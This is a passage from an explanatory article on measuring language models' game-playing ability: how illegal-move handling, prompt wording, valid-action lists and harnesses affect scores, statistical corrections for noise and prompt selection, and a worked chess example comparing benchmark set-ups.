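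In the paper's results for actual play, the model with the verifier still made some illegal moves in seven of the 16 one-player games, although the abstract states that the harness prevents all illegal moves. In the sliding-tile Fifteen Puzzle, 3.4% of its moves were illegal. The verifier had presumably approved moves that the game then rejected.

The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro also favours the smaller model, which had a checker built from many rounds of practice on each game. Testing Gemini 2.5 Pro with the same checker would have shown how much of the difference came from the harness. The prompt may have made the games harder for both models, because it requires a move from the list of valid moves in the game information, and the researchers had removed that list from some games.

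### Whether illegal moves should count against a player

Kaggle's guide advises against listing the legal moves, partly because finding them is part of the challenge in some games, such as checkers, where a player who can capture a piece must do so. On this view, a model that keeps playing illegal moves is a bad player, and a wrapper that corrects them makes it look better than it is. Results from the chess tournament give this view some support. The top-rated Gemini models needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average, while DeepSeek V3.2, which finished last, consistently needed more than five.

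*AutoHarness* argues that losses from illegal moves hide how well a model can choose among legal ones. In *LUDOBENCH*, Qwen-2.5-7B made illegal moves about 40% of the time, so its results also reveal little about its strategy.

In a second set-up of Lucca's experiment, the models saw a numbered list of legal actions and could answer only with a number, which reduced their invalid moves from 98% to zero. They still lost most games to the random player, with Llama winning 10% and Ministral 2%, so eliminating invalid moves did not make them play well. Both models tended to end their turns too early, taking fewer than one action per turn before ending it, compared with 2.8 for the random player.

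But the list did reveal this weakness, as well as large differences between other players. Two commercial models that rank options instead of writing text received the same kind of list, and won 80% and 100% of their games against the random player. In the free-text results, three quarters of Llama's invalid moves were attempts to train a unit in an occupied city, although the prompt included the rule against this.

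Researchers can satisfy both sides by publishing error rates next to scores. For the card game above, they would report that the first model played illegally in 20% of rounds and averaged 8 points per legal move, while the second made no errors and averaged 6. Readers can then decide how much the errors matter. A full account would also report malformed and illegal replies separately, along with the number of retries and fallback actions. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues publish retry rates alongside their chess ratings.

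An average over legal moves can still overstate a model's skill, because illegal moves are more common in difficult positions and excluding them removes some of the hardest decisions. An experimenter can correct for this by presenting the same positions again with the legal moves listed, so that the model has to choose a move in each one.

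## Measuring how much of a score comes from the prompt

Error rates measure how often a wrapper had to reject or replace a move, but not how much the rest of the prompt contributed to a score. To measure that, experimenters have to vary the prompt and record how the score changes.

### Designing the experiment

A good design has five steps:

1. State which ability is in question. A test of planning can include the game's rules in the prompt, while a test of discovery cannot. This choice determines which prompts belong in the comparison.
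2. Change one element of the prompt at a time, such as a hint or the valid-action list, and leave the rest alone.
3. Test several models with every version of the prompt, because the same change can help one and hurt another.
4. Use the same seeds for every combination of model and prompt, so that no combination gets easier boards.
5. Run a random player under every wrapper, with the same retry rules and fallback action as the models.

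Researchers have applied much the same method to chess prompts. In *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents*, Fernandes, Fehring and colleagues (2026) instead tested every combination of two prompts and two harnesses, using one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, on BALROG's five types of BabyAI mission. Their results show why the second step matters. In BALROG's own harness, the model reads the observation and recent history, then chooses an action. In the new two-part harness, one call to the model summarises the scene and another chooses the action. The plain prompt contains little beyond the list of commands, while the guided prompt also explains how each type of mission ends and how to explore. The table shows the percentage of missions completed.

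| Harness | Plain prompt | Guided prompt |
|---|---|---|
| BALROG's | 29.3 | 58.5 |
| Two-part | 59.8 | 65.5 |

Fernandes and colleagues conclude that the two-part harness is less sensitive to the prompt, but its plain prompt also corrects a misleading description of the "pick up" command in BALROG's plain prompt. On missions to pick something up, the model succeeded 17% of the time in BALROG's harness and 94% in the two-part one, so some of the new harness's apparent advantage probably comes from that one corrected phrase. The correction can't explain all of the advantage, because the two-part harness also did better on missions that only require walking to an object (95% versus 80%). Rerunning BALROG's prompt with the phrase corrected would have shown how much the misleading description lowered the score.

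Removing one element at a time can hide the effect of elements that give the agent the same information. If a rule and a worked example both reveal that a door needs a key, removing either one may leave the score unchanged, and the experimenter might conclude that neither matters. The experimenter can detect this overlap by also adding each element separately to a bare prompt.

A result from one game may not carry over to another. *ASK in the Dark* (2026) varied the components of a prompt in three game environments with two small Qwen models, and no component was best in all three.

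### A score as a sum of effects

In a hypothetical dungeon game, the score is the percentage of games won. Models A and B both play it with two prompts, one with an action menu and one with a valid-action list.

| | Menu | List | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 52 | 60 | 56 |
| Model B | 36 | 68 | 52 |
| Average | 44 | 64 | 54 |

Model A wins more often with the menu, and model B wins more often with the list. A simple model of the scores breaks each one into parts:

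score = overall average + model effect + wrapper effect + interaction + noise

The overall average is 54. Model A averages 56, so its model effect is +2, and model B's is −2. The menu's wrapper effect is −10 and the list's is +10. Without an interaction, model A would score 54 + 2 − 10 = 46 with the menu. It scores 52, so the interaction for that combination is +6. The same calculation gives −6 for model A with the list, −6 for model B with the menu, and +6 for model B with the list.

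The ranking reverses because the interaction (6 points) is larger than the model effect (2 points). Without the interaction, model A would lead by 4 points under both wrappers. This calculation treats the four scores as exact, but in a real experiment some of the 6 points would be noise.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses a version of this equation with additional terms for the individual test items and the model's randomness setting. Messing counts different harnesses as different prompts, so the prompt terms include the effects of the harness.

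Interactions also appear in recent results. In *CausalGame* (2026), a test of causal reasoning in games, GPT-5.5 at high effort averaged 9.4 points more when it ran as an agent than with prompting alone, while GLM-5.2's average hardly changed. A score ceiling can produce an interaction too, because a model that already wins 95% of its games can gain at most five points from a hint.

### Correcting for a random player

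A valid-action list makes a game easier even for a player that understands nothing. Suppose a random player wins 4% of the dungeon games with the menu and 20% with the list. The usual correction is:

corrected score = (score − random baseline) / (maximum − random baseline)

With the menu, model A gets (52 − 4) / (100 − 4) = 50%. With the list, it gets (60 − 20) / (100 − 20), which is also 50%, so its eight extra points are no more than luck would add. Model B rises from 33% to 60%, so the list did more for it than improve its odds of choosing correctly by luck.

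The formula is exact for a player that plays some of its games correctly and the rest at random. Model A would fit this description if it played half its games correctly under both wrappers. Real models are more likely to play correctly at only some steps of every game, so the corrected score is only a rough guide.

The correction also removes only luck. It can't account for what a list gives away, such as which key fits a door.

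The corrected score also depends on the maximum used. On FrozenLake's slippery grid, Jev reached the goal in 13.4% of games, and random moves reached it in 6.6%. Jev's corrected score is 7% against a maximum of 100%, but 10% against a maximum of 74.8%, the success rate of the best possible play. A corrected score is negative when the model plays worse than chance.

### Noise and paired comparisons

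A model that wins half its games in the long run may win noticeably more or less than half of the next 25. The *standard error* measures how far a score typically lies from its long-run value. If a model wins a share *p* of *n* independent games, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At a win rate of 50%, this gives 10 percentage points for 25 games and 5 points for 100, so halving the standard error takes four times as many games.

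Comparisons are noisier than single scores. If two scores each have a standard error of 5 points, their difference has a standard error of about 7. An interaction compares two differences, so its standard error is about 10. In the dungeon game, model A leads by 16 points with the menu and trails by 8 with the list, a change of 24 points. With 100 games per combination, that change is 2.4 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. With 25 games, it is 1.2 standard errors, and the reversal could easily be due to chance.

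Using the same seeds reduces this noise, because an easy board then helps both sides of a comparison. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference on each test item first and then the standard error of those differences. Suppose model A played the same 100 boards under both wrappers, with these results:

| | Won with the list | Lost with the list |
|---|---|---|
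| Won with the menu | 46 | 6 |
| Lost with the menu | 14 | 34 |

The list gains 14 games and loses 6, a difference of 8 points. The standard error is 7.0 points if the experimenter ignores the pairing and 4.4 points if they use it. Matching the paired precision with unpaired games would take about two and a half times as many games. Even with pairing, the gain is only 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance of about two. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to more than two models on the same items, using a repeated-measures analysis.

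Pairing works less well when a game has random events during play. A seed fixes the starting board, but once two players make different moves, the same random numbers may produce different monsters or dice rolls.

Replaying a board adds less information than playing a new one. In Miller's example, the difficulty of the questions is spread evenly from impossible to trivial. Asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking it four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the choice of questions also adds noise. Fernandes and colleagues played each type of mission 120 times, but on only 20 boards. Their reported uncertainties measure the spread between six passes through those boards, so they don't account for the possibility that the 20 boards were unusually easy or hard.

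Standard errors can fail completely when there are few games. Paglieri and colleagues ran five NetHack games per model and listed several models' scores as 0.00 ± 0.00. The uncertainty is zero only because all five games had the same result. A model that made some progress in 45% of its games would still have a 5% chance of making none in five. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) also notes that standard intervals are unreliable on small benchmarks.

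### The bias of reporting the best prompt

Developers often try several prompts and report the highest score. That score tends to overstate performance because it is partly luck. Suppose they try ten equally good prompts, and each score has an independent standard error of 5 points. On average, the highest score will be 1.54 standard errors, or about 7.7 points, above the true value.

This bias is called the *winner's curse*. The multiplier grows slowly with the number of prompts. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives it as about 1.03 for four prompts and 1.77 for 16, which correspond to 5 and 9 points in this example.

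Testing all the prompts on the same seeds reduces the bias, because an easy set of boards raises every score and gives no prompt an advantage. If the prompts share half of the variance, the bias for ten prompts falls from 7.7 to 5.4 points. Real differences in quality reduce the bias further, because part of the top-scoring prompt's lead then comes from being better.

Hu and Tang measured the effect in experiments where Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for classifying text and solving school maths problems. The software kept a new version if it scored better on a fixed set of test items. With 16 items, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on those items than on new ones. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Choosing a game prompt by its score on a few seeds inflates the score in the same way.

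Choosing the prompt on some seeds and reporting its score on others removes the bias, because luck on the first set doesn't affect the score on the second. In Hu and Tang's experiments, testing on 64 fresh items removed the average bias in the reported gain, but noise still put single estimates off by about 6 points. Reporting the average over all ten prompts also avoids the bias, because no prompt is selected.

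Fernandes and colleagues used separate seeds in this way when they searched automatically for better BabyAI prompts. For 59 prompts that the search had kept for the two-part harness, they published scores on both the 20 boards used to select the prompts and fresh boards. On average, the prompts scored about 5 points higher on the selection boards. The winner's curse may not explain the whole gap, because the selection boards may have been easier for some missions.

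An improvement measured on a small selection set can disappear on new boards. On missions to put one object next to another, a revised version of the guided prompt raised the success rate on the selection boards from 5% to 30%. On fresh boards, its success rate was 8.3%, the same as the original guided prompt's.

### New wordings and new names

A well-designed comparison measures how much a prompt affects a model's score, but not whether the model understands the game. A more direct test of understanding is to reword the prompt without changing the rules. If the model's play reflects the rules, it should play about as well with the new wording.

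In *MEMO*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) had six models play tournaments of Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker with three cards, under five descriptions of the game. The descriptions were written in the style of a gladiator arena, a computer system, a temple, a friendly game night and a spy mission. They compared the leaderboards using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The values varied widely, and two models often switched order from one description to another.

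This doesn't show that wording alone changed the rankings. Poker involves a lot of luck, and Xie and colleagues do not report a second tournament with the same description, which would have shown how much the rankings change by chance. The descriptions also differ in content. Only the friendly one explains that two players can never hold the same card, which helps in guessing an opponent's hand. The gladiator version calls for ruthless tactics, which could encourage a model to bet.

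*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reworded the story in a bluffing game in two plainer ways, as a formal description and as a bare list of payoffs. Claude Haiku bluffed in 58 to 59% of relevant situations under all three versions. GPT-4o-mini bluffed in 8% with the original story, 67% with the formal description and 65% with the list of payoffs. Each condition had only ten games, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The first version of the paper had reported no bluffing under the two new descriptions because of an error in how the software logged the games, so a surprising prompt effect is a good reason to check the logs.

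Prompt wording sometimes has little effect on scores. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (2025) tested two models on a game of coded clues with 625 combinations of prompts. Each model's results varied little across the combinations, and a model's size predicted its performance better than the prompt did. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, four prompts gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%.

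Renaming the objects tests whether a model relies on what it already knows about the words. An experimenter could replace "key" with "vrel" everywhere, in both the rules and the observations. If the score falls, the model had probably been relying on its knowledge of keys. But a made-up word may also be harder to read and repeat correctly. Using a different familiar word, such as "spoon", avoids this problem. Each object must also keep a distinct name, unlike the objects in TextAtari.

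### Asking about the game outside play

Experimenters can also ask a model about the game directly. A model that answers correctly but plays badly may have trouble planning or formatting its moves. One that answers wrongly may have misread the game or never learned the relevant fact.

*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an automatic test called Task2Quiz. The test uses 30 worlds built with TextWorld, ranging from three rooms and six objects to 20 rooms and 32 objects. The software builds each world from a list of facts, so it can check every answer without a human or a second model.

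In the first stage, the agent carries out short tasks, such as fetching a key from another room. The software chooses tasks that together lead through all the reachable rooms and objects. It also locks 40% of the doors or containers and adds useless objects as distractions. There are 224 tasks in all.

In the second stage, the agent answers 1,967 questions from its memory of the tasks. The questions cover where things are, which rooms connect, which direction one room lies from another, which key fits which lock, and whether things are open or locked. If the agent never had a chance to learn a fact, the correct answer is "non-answerable". For example, an agent that never entered the kitchen should give that answer when asked where the apple in the kitchen is.

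The table shows selected results as percentages. A-MEM is one of three memory systems that Liu and colleagues tested as alternatives to keeping the full history in the prompt.

| Model | Tasks completed | Quiz, all questions | Quiz, location | Quiz, open or locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8 | 50.2 | 62.5 | 35.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, full history | 63.8 | 54.3 | 68.4 | 27.6 |
| GLM-4.6, full history | 61.2 | 52.4 | 62.9 | 35.7 |
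| Qwen3-32B, full history | 34.4 | 58.6 | 63.4 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, A-MEM | 18.3 | 60.3 | 61.1 | 46.5 |

GPT-5.1 completed twice as many tasks as Qwen3-32B but did worse on the quiz. GLM-4.6 completed every task in the smallest worlds and far fewer in the larger ones, while its quiz scores stayed fairly stable. Liu and colleagues conclude that completing tasks is a poor measure of how well an agent understands its surroundings. Agents completed fewer tasks with each of the three memory systems, and usually scored lower on the quiz too, perhaps because summaries lose details.

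The scoring weakens the comparison between models. An agent that explores little has more questions for which "non-answerable" is correct, and it can get these right without knowing anything about the world. Liu and colleagues report that models often earned their points this way on questions about directions and connections. Qwen3-32B with A-MEM had the highest quiz score but completed only 18.3% of its tasks, so its score may reflect how little it saw. The same effect could explain why scores stayed stable in larger worlds.

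Liu and colleagues also argue that the main obstacle is too little exploration, because the models did worst on questions about whether things were open or locked, which an agent often has to find out by trying them. But an agent that never tried a chest can still be marked correct by answering "non-answerable". The models did poorly on questions where that was the right answer, so they were also bad at recognising what they did not know.

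The comparison would be fairer if every model saw the same recorded game before the quiz. The quiz also needs its own random baseline, because guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right.

Paglieri and colleagues asked seven models five questions about NetHack, then checked by hand whether each model avoided the corresponding mistakes during play. GPT-4o answered all five correctly, including that eating rotten food can kill the player and that climbing the stairs out of the first level ends the game. In play, it still ate rotten food and climbed those stairs, which Paglieri and colleagues call a "knowing-doing gap". It avoided overeating and praying to an angry god, and the fifth situation never came up.

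The quiz also separates models that make the same mistake for different reasons. Gemini 1.5 Pro climbed the stairs too, but it had answered that question wrongly, so it may not have known that climbing them was a mistake.

GPT-4o may have eaten the food knowing that it was rotten, or it may have known that rotten food is dangerous without realising that this food was rotten. NetHack doesn't label old corpses as rotten, so the player has to remember when the monster died, and BALROG's prompt includes only the last 16 observations. The quiz question also mentions rotten food, whereas a player has to notice the danger without help.

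An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by copying the conversation just before the model eats and asking in the copy whether the food is safe. If the model answers that the food is dangerous but eats it in the real game, it has failed to act on information it had. If it answers that the food is safe, it has failed to track the state of the game. The stairs are a clearer case of a knowing-doing gap, since the model only needs to track which level it is on.

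### Whether a model has an ability apart from its prompt

A model can have information that its score doesn't reflect. Probes have recovered accurate maps from the internal activity of models that then chose bad moves. This gives some support to researchers who, as is often the case, treat competence as something inside the model that prompts reveal or hide. But a model does nothing without an input, and even the probes measured its activity while it processed a particular prompt.

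Competence can be defined as the best performance that any prompt can bring out. The effort to find such a prompt and harness is called *elicitation*. Fernandes and colleagues' results show that a score from one harness can greatly understate what a model can do. In BALROG's harness, GPT-OSS-20B completed none of its missions to put one object next to another, with either the plain or the guided prompt, but it completed 72.5% of them in the two-part harness with optimised prompts.

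But the best possible prompt for most games is a walkthrough, which leaves little to test. Even the 72.5% depends on outside help, because the software that rewrote the prompts had a description of the game's physics that the player never saw. A definition based on the best prompt is useful only if it excludes prompts that do the part of the task being tested. With that limit, success well above chance shows that the model has the ability, but failure shows only that no prompt tried so far has worked.

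Messing treats the prompts in an experiment as a sample from a larger set and estimates the average score over that set. The prompts must all test the same thing, so one with a walkthrough would not belong with one that states only the rules. Playing more games does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from using few prompts. If scores typically vary by 6 points from one prompt to another, an estimate of the average from a single prompt is uncertain by about 6 points, and an estimate from four prompts by about 3. The average still depends on which prompts the researchers consider reasonable.

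*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* instead treats the prompt as part of the environment, because an agent cannot choose its prompt. On this view, a model that fails under one fair wording has failed part of the test, so its worst score across wordings matters as much as its average. This makes sense for an agent that has to work with whatever instructions its users write.

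Which model is better can depend on the definition of competence. In the dungeon game, model A has the higher average score (56 to 52) and the higher worst score (52 to 36), but model B has the higher best score (68 to 60). Anyone claiming that one model is more competent therefore has to state which of these scores they are comparing.

It therefore makes little sense to speak of competence apart from any prompt, but experiments can test whether competence holds across a stated range of prompts. Claude Haiku's bluffing rate held steady across three descriptions of one game. GPT-4o-mini's rate was 8% or about 66% depending on the description, so no single number describes how often it bluffs.

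## A worked example: the same models playing chess under different prompts

Chess is convenient for trying out these methods because a program can check whether each move is legal, and chess engines, which play far better than any person, can judge how good it is. *LLM CHESS* tested two models, Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini, in ten set-ups against a player that moves at random. In one set-up, the models could not look up the legal moves. This seems to either help or hurt o4-mini, depending on which other set-up it is compared with.

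### One position in several notations

Suppose White opens by moving a pawn to e4, Black replies with a pawn to e5, and White moves a knight to f3. *Portable Game Notation* (PGN) records the game as a list of moves:

```
1. e4 e5 2. Nf3
```

An *ASCII board* is a character map made of ordinary keyboard characters, with capital letters for White's pieces:

```
r n b q k b n r
p p p p . p p p
. . . . . . . .
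. . . . p . . .
. . . . P . . .
. . . . . N . .
P P P P . P P P
R N B Q K B . R
```

A Unicode board has the same layout but uses chess symbols such as ♞ instead of letters. *Forsyth–Edwards Notation* (FEN) fits the position on one line:

```
rnbqkbnr/pppp1ppp/8/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 2
```

The slashes separate the rows, and each digit stands for that many empty squares. The letter "b" means Black moves next, and "KQkq" means both players may still castle on either side. The dash means no *en passant* capture (a special pawn capture possible for one move only) is available. The last two numbers are move counters.

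The two board drawings leave out castling rights and en passant availability, so two positions with the same drawing can have different legal moves. PGN implies everything in the FEN, but the model has to replay the game to work out where the pieces are.

### How LLM CHESS works

In the standard set-up, the model plays Black and starts a new conversation for every move, with no record of earlier moves. The prompt tells the model that it is a professional chess player and offers it three tools, which show the board in Unicode, list the legal moves, and make a move. The model has ten conversation turns to make its move and three attempts per turn to give a usable reply. If it exceeds either limit, it loses. A game that reaches 100 moves per player is a draw.

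Each model played 30 games, and its score is the average result, with a win counting as 100, a draw as 50 and a loss as 0. A score near 50 is not evidence of chess skill. Saplin, one of the benchmark's creators, had two random players play each other 1,000 times, and White won only 10.5% of the games. Since White has the advantage of moving first, a random player with the black pieces would score between 45 and 50. Qwen2.5-Max drew 29 of its 30 games and won none, for a score of 48.3.

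Models lost mostly through instruction errors, meaning that they ran out of attempts or turns, rather than by checkmate. On average, these errors ended 71.9% of all games for the 29 models without extended reasoning and 24.4% for the 15 reasoning models. The random player checkmated the first group in 2.8% of games and never checkmated the second. These averages exclude another 35 models, which lost every game through instruction errors.

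A further experiment suggests that such errors can hide chess ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and two copies of GPT-4.1 Mini each proposed a reply, and GPT-4.1 combined the proposals into a final answer. This team scored 78.9, compared with 41.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. With DeepSeek-R1 in Gemini's place, the team scored 62.9, compared with 32.3 for DeepSeek-R1 alone. Neither team lost a game to instruction errors. GPT-4.1 scored only 43.8 by itself, so the better moves probably came from the reasoning models.

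### Two baselines, two conclusions

The table shows the scores of Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini, both at low reasoning effort.

| Change to the standard set-up | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| Board always in the prompt | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| Legal moves always in the prompt | 68.3 | 93.3 |
| Both in the prompt, only the move tool left | 71.7 | 96.7 |
| ASCII board | 63.3 | 88.3 |
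| FEN board | 63.3 | 95.0 |
| FEN board and no legal moves | 36.7 | 86.7 |
| Previous moves added | 75.0 | 76.7 |
| Previous moves added, only the move tool left | 66.7 | 95.0 |
| Model plays White | 78.3 | 83.3 |

*LLM CHESS* calls its seventh set-up "No Legal Moves". Compared with the standard set-up, o4-mini seems to gain 13.4 points from not having the list of legal moves. The main text draws this conclusion and suggests that some models may do better relying on their own reasoning.

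But this set-up also switched the board from Unicode to FEN, because a model without the list needs to know about castling and en passant. The right baseline is therefore the FEN board with the list still available, where o4-mini scored 95.0. Removing the list lowered that score by 8.3 points. The researchers make this comparison in the appendix and report a decline, so the paper contains both conclusions. The choice of baseline hardly matters for Grok 3 Mini, which lost 25.0 points by one comparison and 26.6 by the other.

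Even the better comparison, which removes the legal-move tool, also leaves the model with two tools instead of three. o4-mini scored higher in every set-up that replaced a tool with text in the prompt, so the benefit of choosing between fewer tools may hide part of the harm from losing the list of legal moves.

In the standard set-up, the model could already ask for the list of legal moves, so the row with the list always in the prompt does not measure the value of the list either. o4-mini gained 20 points from seeing the list without having to ask.

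### Which differences are larger than the noise

With only 30 games per score, chance could explain many of these differences. The standard error of a score is at most √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is its value when no games are drawn. With FEN but no list of legal moves, o4-mini's standard error is at most 6.2 points. Adding the list lowers that limit to 4.0. The standard error of the difference is therefore at most √(6.2² + 4.0²) = 7.4 points.

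| Comparison | Difference | Largest standard error | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini: legal moves removed, FEN in both | −8.3 | 7.4 | 1.1 |
| Grok 3 Mini: legal moves removed, FEN in both | −26.6 | 12.4 | 2.1 |
| o4-mini: FEN instead of Unicode | +21.7 | 9.0 | 2.4 |
| o4-mini: ASCII instead of Unicode | +15.0 | 10.0 | 1.5 |
| o4-mini: only the move tool left | +23.4 | 8.7 | 2.7 |
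| Grok 3 Mini: only the move tool left | +10.0 | 12.1 | 0.8 |

Grok 3 Mini's drop without the list is larger than the usual threshold of about two standard errors, even on this cautious estimate. To score 36.7, it must have lost at least eight more games than it won. A random opponent rarely delivers checkmate, so most of those losses were probably forfeits after illegal moves.

The drop for o4-mini does not pass the test. Even if o4-mini had lost no games in either set-up, which would make the standard error as small as possible, the drop would be only 1.7 standard errors. The experiment doesn't show whether o4-mini plays worse without the list, and it gives no good reason to think that o4-mini plays better.

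It also doesn't establish that Grok 3 Mini depends on the list more than o4-mini does. Grok's drop is 18.3 points larger, but the standard error of that difference could be as high as 14.5 points.

Two of o4-mini's gains are still detectable with these cautious estimates, the one from the FEN board and the one from having only the move tool. Both are measured against the same baseline of 73.3, so a baseline that was low by chance would have inflated both. But o4-mini scored 70.9 in a longer run of 74 games, so the baseline was probably not too low. Grok 3 Mini may also be affected by such changes, because a gain of 10 points is too small to detect with these estimates. In a longer run, 79% of Grok's games were draws. If its baseline games were drawn at the same rate, the standard error of its baseline would be about 4 points instead of 9.

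Measuring single moves can reveal effects that don't show up in game results. The researchers counted *blunders*, moves that lower the player's estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. Adding the previous moves to the prompt cut o4-mini's blunder rate from 11.2% to 1.6% of moves, but raised its score by only 3.4 points. For Grok 3 Mini, the blunder rate fell from 9.1% to 3.5%. A player can blunder against a random opponent and still win, because the opponent often fails to take advantage.

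### Testing the list without changing the notation

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner test of the legal-move list. Models were given the same 1,000 positions in FEN with and without the list. The table shows how often each model chose a legal move, and how often it chose one of the three best moves according to the chess engine Stockfish. Both figures are percentages of all positions.

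| Model | Legal, no list | Legal, with list | Top three, no list | Top three, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0 | 99.6 | 62.0 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 99.4 | 40.5 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6 | 97.5 | 29.3 | 25.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.4 | 99.6 | 18.2 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.8 | 96.2 | 2.1 | 13.4 |
| Random player | – | 100.0 | – | 14.8 |

The list helped every model play legally but did not help the first three find strong moves. Their top-three rates each fell by about three points. Each decline could be chance, but a large improvement would have been visible. With the list, GPT-4.1 replaced illegal moves with mostly mediocre legal ones.

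When the prompt listed the legal moves, Qwen3-8B's legal-move rate rose from 9.8% to 96.2%, but it found top-three moves no more often than a random player did. Almost all of its improvement came from being shown which moves were possible, which is why results from prompts with such a list need a random baseline.

In full games, avoiding illegal moves matters more because a player who keeps making them forfeits. Liu and colleagues rated five models with and without the list in the same playing mode, and all five rated higher with it, by 37 to 203 points. The largest gain, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, is 1.9 standard errors, so the improvement across all five models is better evidence than any one model's gain.

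### Chess as a text to continue

Some earlier results suggested that a list could hurt performance. In November 2024, the blogger Dynomight tested language models against Stockfish at its weakest setting, and almost all lost badly. The exception was gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older OpenAI *completion model*, which continues a text instead of replying to messages in a chat.

The format suits chess because a game record is a text that a model can continue. Carlini gave the model a PGN record whose heading named Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players, with ratings of 2900 and 2800. After "1. e4", the model continued with "e5", a standard reply. Carlini found that it played very well even in positions that had never appeared online. Mathieu Acher's *Debunking the Chessboard* (2023) estimated the model's rating at about 1750 on the Elo scale, where stronger players have higher numbers.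 The model still made illegal moves in 16% of games, and the chat models were much less reliable.

Chat models could do better with the right prompt. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, describes the two changes that helped most in Dynomight's follow-up experiments with GPT-4o:

- **Examples:** the prompt included three sample inputs with suitable replies.
- **Repetition:** the model had to write out all the previous moves before adding its own.

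With such changes, GPT-4o played almost as well as the completion model. Repeating the moves turns part of the chat reply back into a game record, which the model then continues. Willison also cites an OpenAI paper reporting that GPT-4's training data included PGN games by players rated 1800 or higher, so a prompt that resembles those records may let the model use more of what it has learned.

Dynomight also found that listing the legal moves made play worse. This may be because a long list makes the prompt look less like a game record. Saplin worried instead that a list might turn chess into picking an item and distract the model from trying to win. The order of the list could also matter. A reader's comment under Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) points out that an engine may list moves from best to worst, which would reward a model for choosing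 near the top.

These results don't contradict Grok 3 Mini's drop without the list. GPT-4o could continue a familiar kind of record, while Grok's prompt gave a single position with no history, so it had to work out the legal moves from the board.

Liu and colleagues tested something close to this difference with a "blindfold" mode, in which the model reads the moves so far but not the board. Without a list of legal moves, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's legal-move rate rose from 68.4% with FEN to 77.3% with the move history, and Qwen3-235B's rose from 64.2% to 75.3%. Reasoning models did worse with the history. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 82.5% to 44.6%, and o3 from 98.0% to 86.9%.

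The models' replies suggest a reason. DeepSeek-R1 tried to rebuild the board from the moves, which is hard in a long game. Claude seemed to rebuild it too, without writing much. Other models without extended reasoning, including Qwen3-235B, mostly seemed to continue from the last move and guess. Qwen's guesses were legal more often than the moves it chose from the FEN, but its top-three rate was about the same, at 17.2% with the history and 17.0% with the FEN.

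### Familiar and unfamiliar positions

If models play partly by continuing familiar records, they should do worse when a position resembles nothing in those records. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested this with three sets of 500 positions:

- **Known positions** had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players.
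- **Near positions** came from ten random moves by each side and did not appear in the database.
- **Novel positions** had both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

Every prompt gave the position in FEN and asked for the best move with a short justification, but did not list the legal moves. The models ran at their lowest reasoning settings. The table shows the percentage of illegal moves.

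| Model | Known | Near | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2 | 8.2 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2 | 17.0 | 72.0 |

GPT-5 with minimal reasoning also made illegal moves in at least 70% of novel positions. The rules are the same in every position, so Pleiss and colleagues regard this as their strongest evidence that the models rely on familiar patterns.

The same rules can be harder to follow in a novel position, because randomly placed pieces often attack the king and a player in check has far fewer legal moves. In one published example, two of the models chose moves that left White in check. Comparing positions with similar numbers of legal moves would show how much of the increase in illegal moves comes from unfamiliarity.

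The harness also inflated Claude's figure. It cut off Claude's replies at 1,024 tokens, and 200 of the 500 replies about novel positions reached that limit. In all 200, Claude had started reasoning in ordinary text before giving the required answer. Among the other 300, the illegal-move rate was 54.3%. The researchers count the cut-off replies as failures because the prompt asked for the answer alone. That is fair for a test of following instructions, but it makes the 72.0% figure too pessimistic as a measure of chess ability.

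More reasoning helped considerably. The study measured how much value each move lost, in hundredths of a pawn, and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to moderate cut the average loss from about 846 to 299 in novel positions, and from about 51 to 12 in known ones. Pleiss and colleagues argue that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, because the percentage reduction was larger in known positions. But this argument is less well supported than the measurements themselves, because the absolute improvement was far larger in novel positions, where the model had little to recall.

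The test positions can also affect whether a prompt change appears to matter. A legal-move list could hardly help Gemini 3 Flash in known positions, where only 0.2% of its moves were illegal, but the list could correct half of the model's moves in novel positions. The random opponent in *LLM CHESS* soon leads the game away from familiar openings, so the list probably looks more valuable in that benchmark than it would against a sensible opponent.

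### How researchers test newer models

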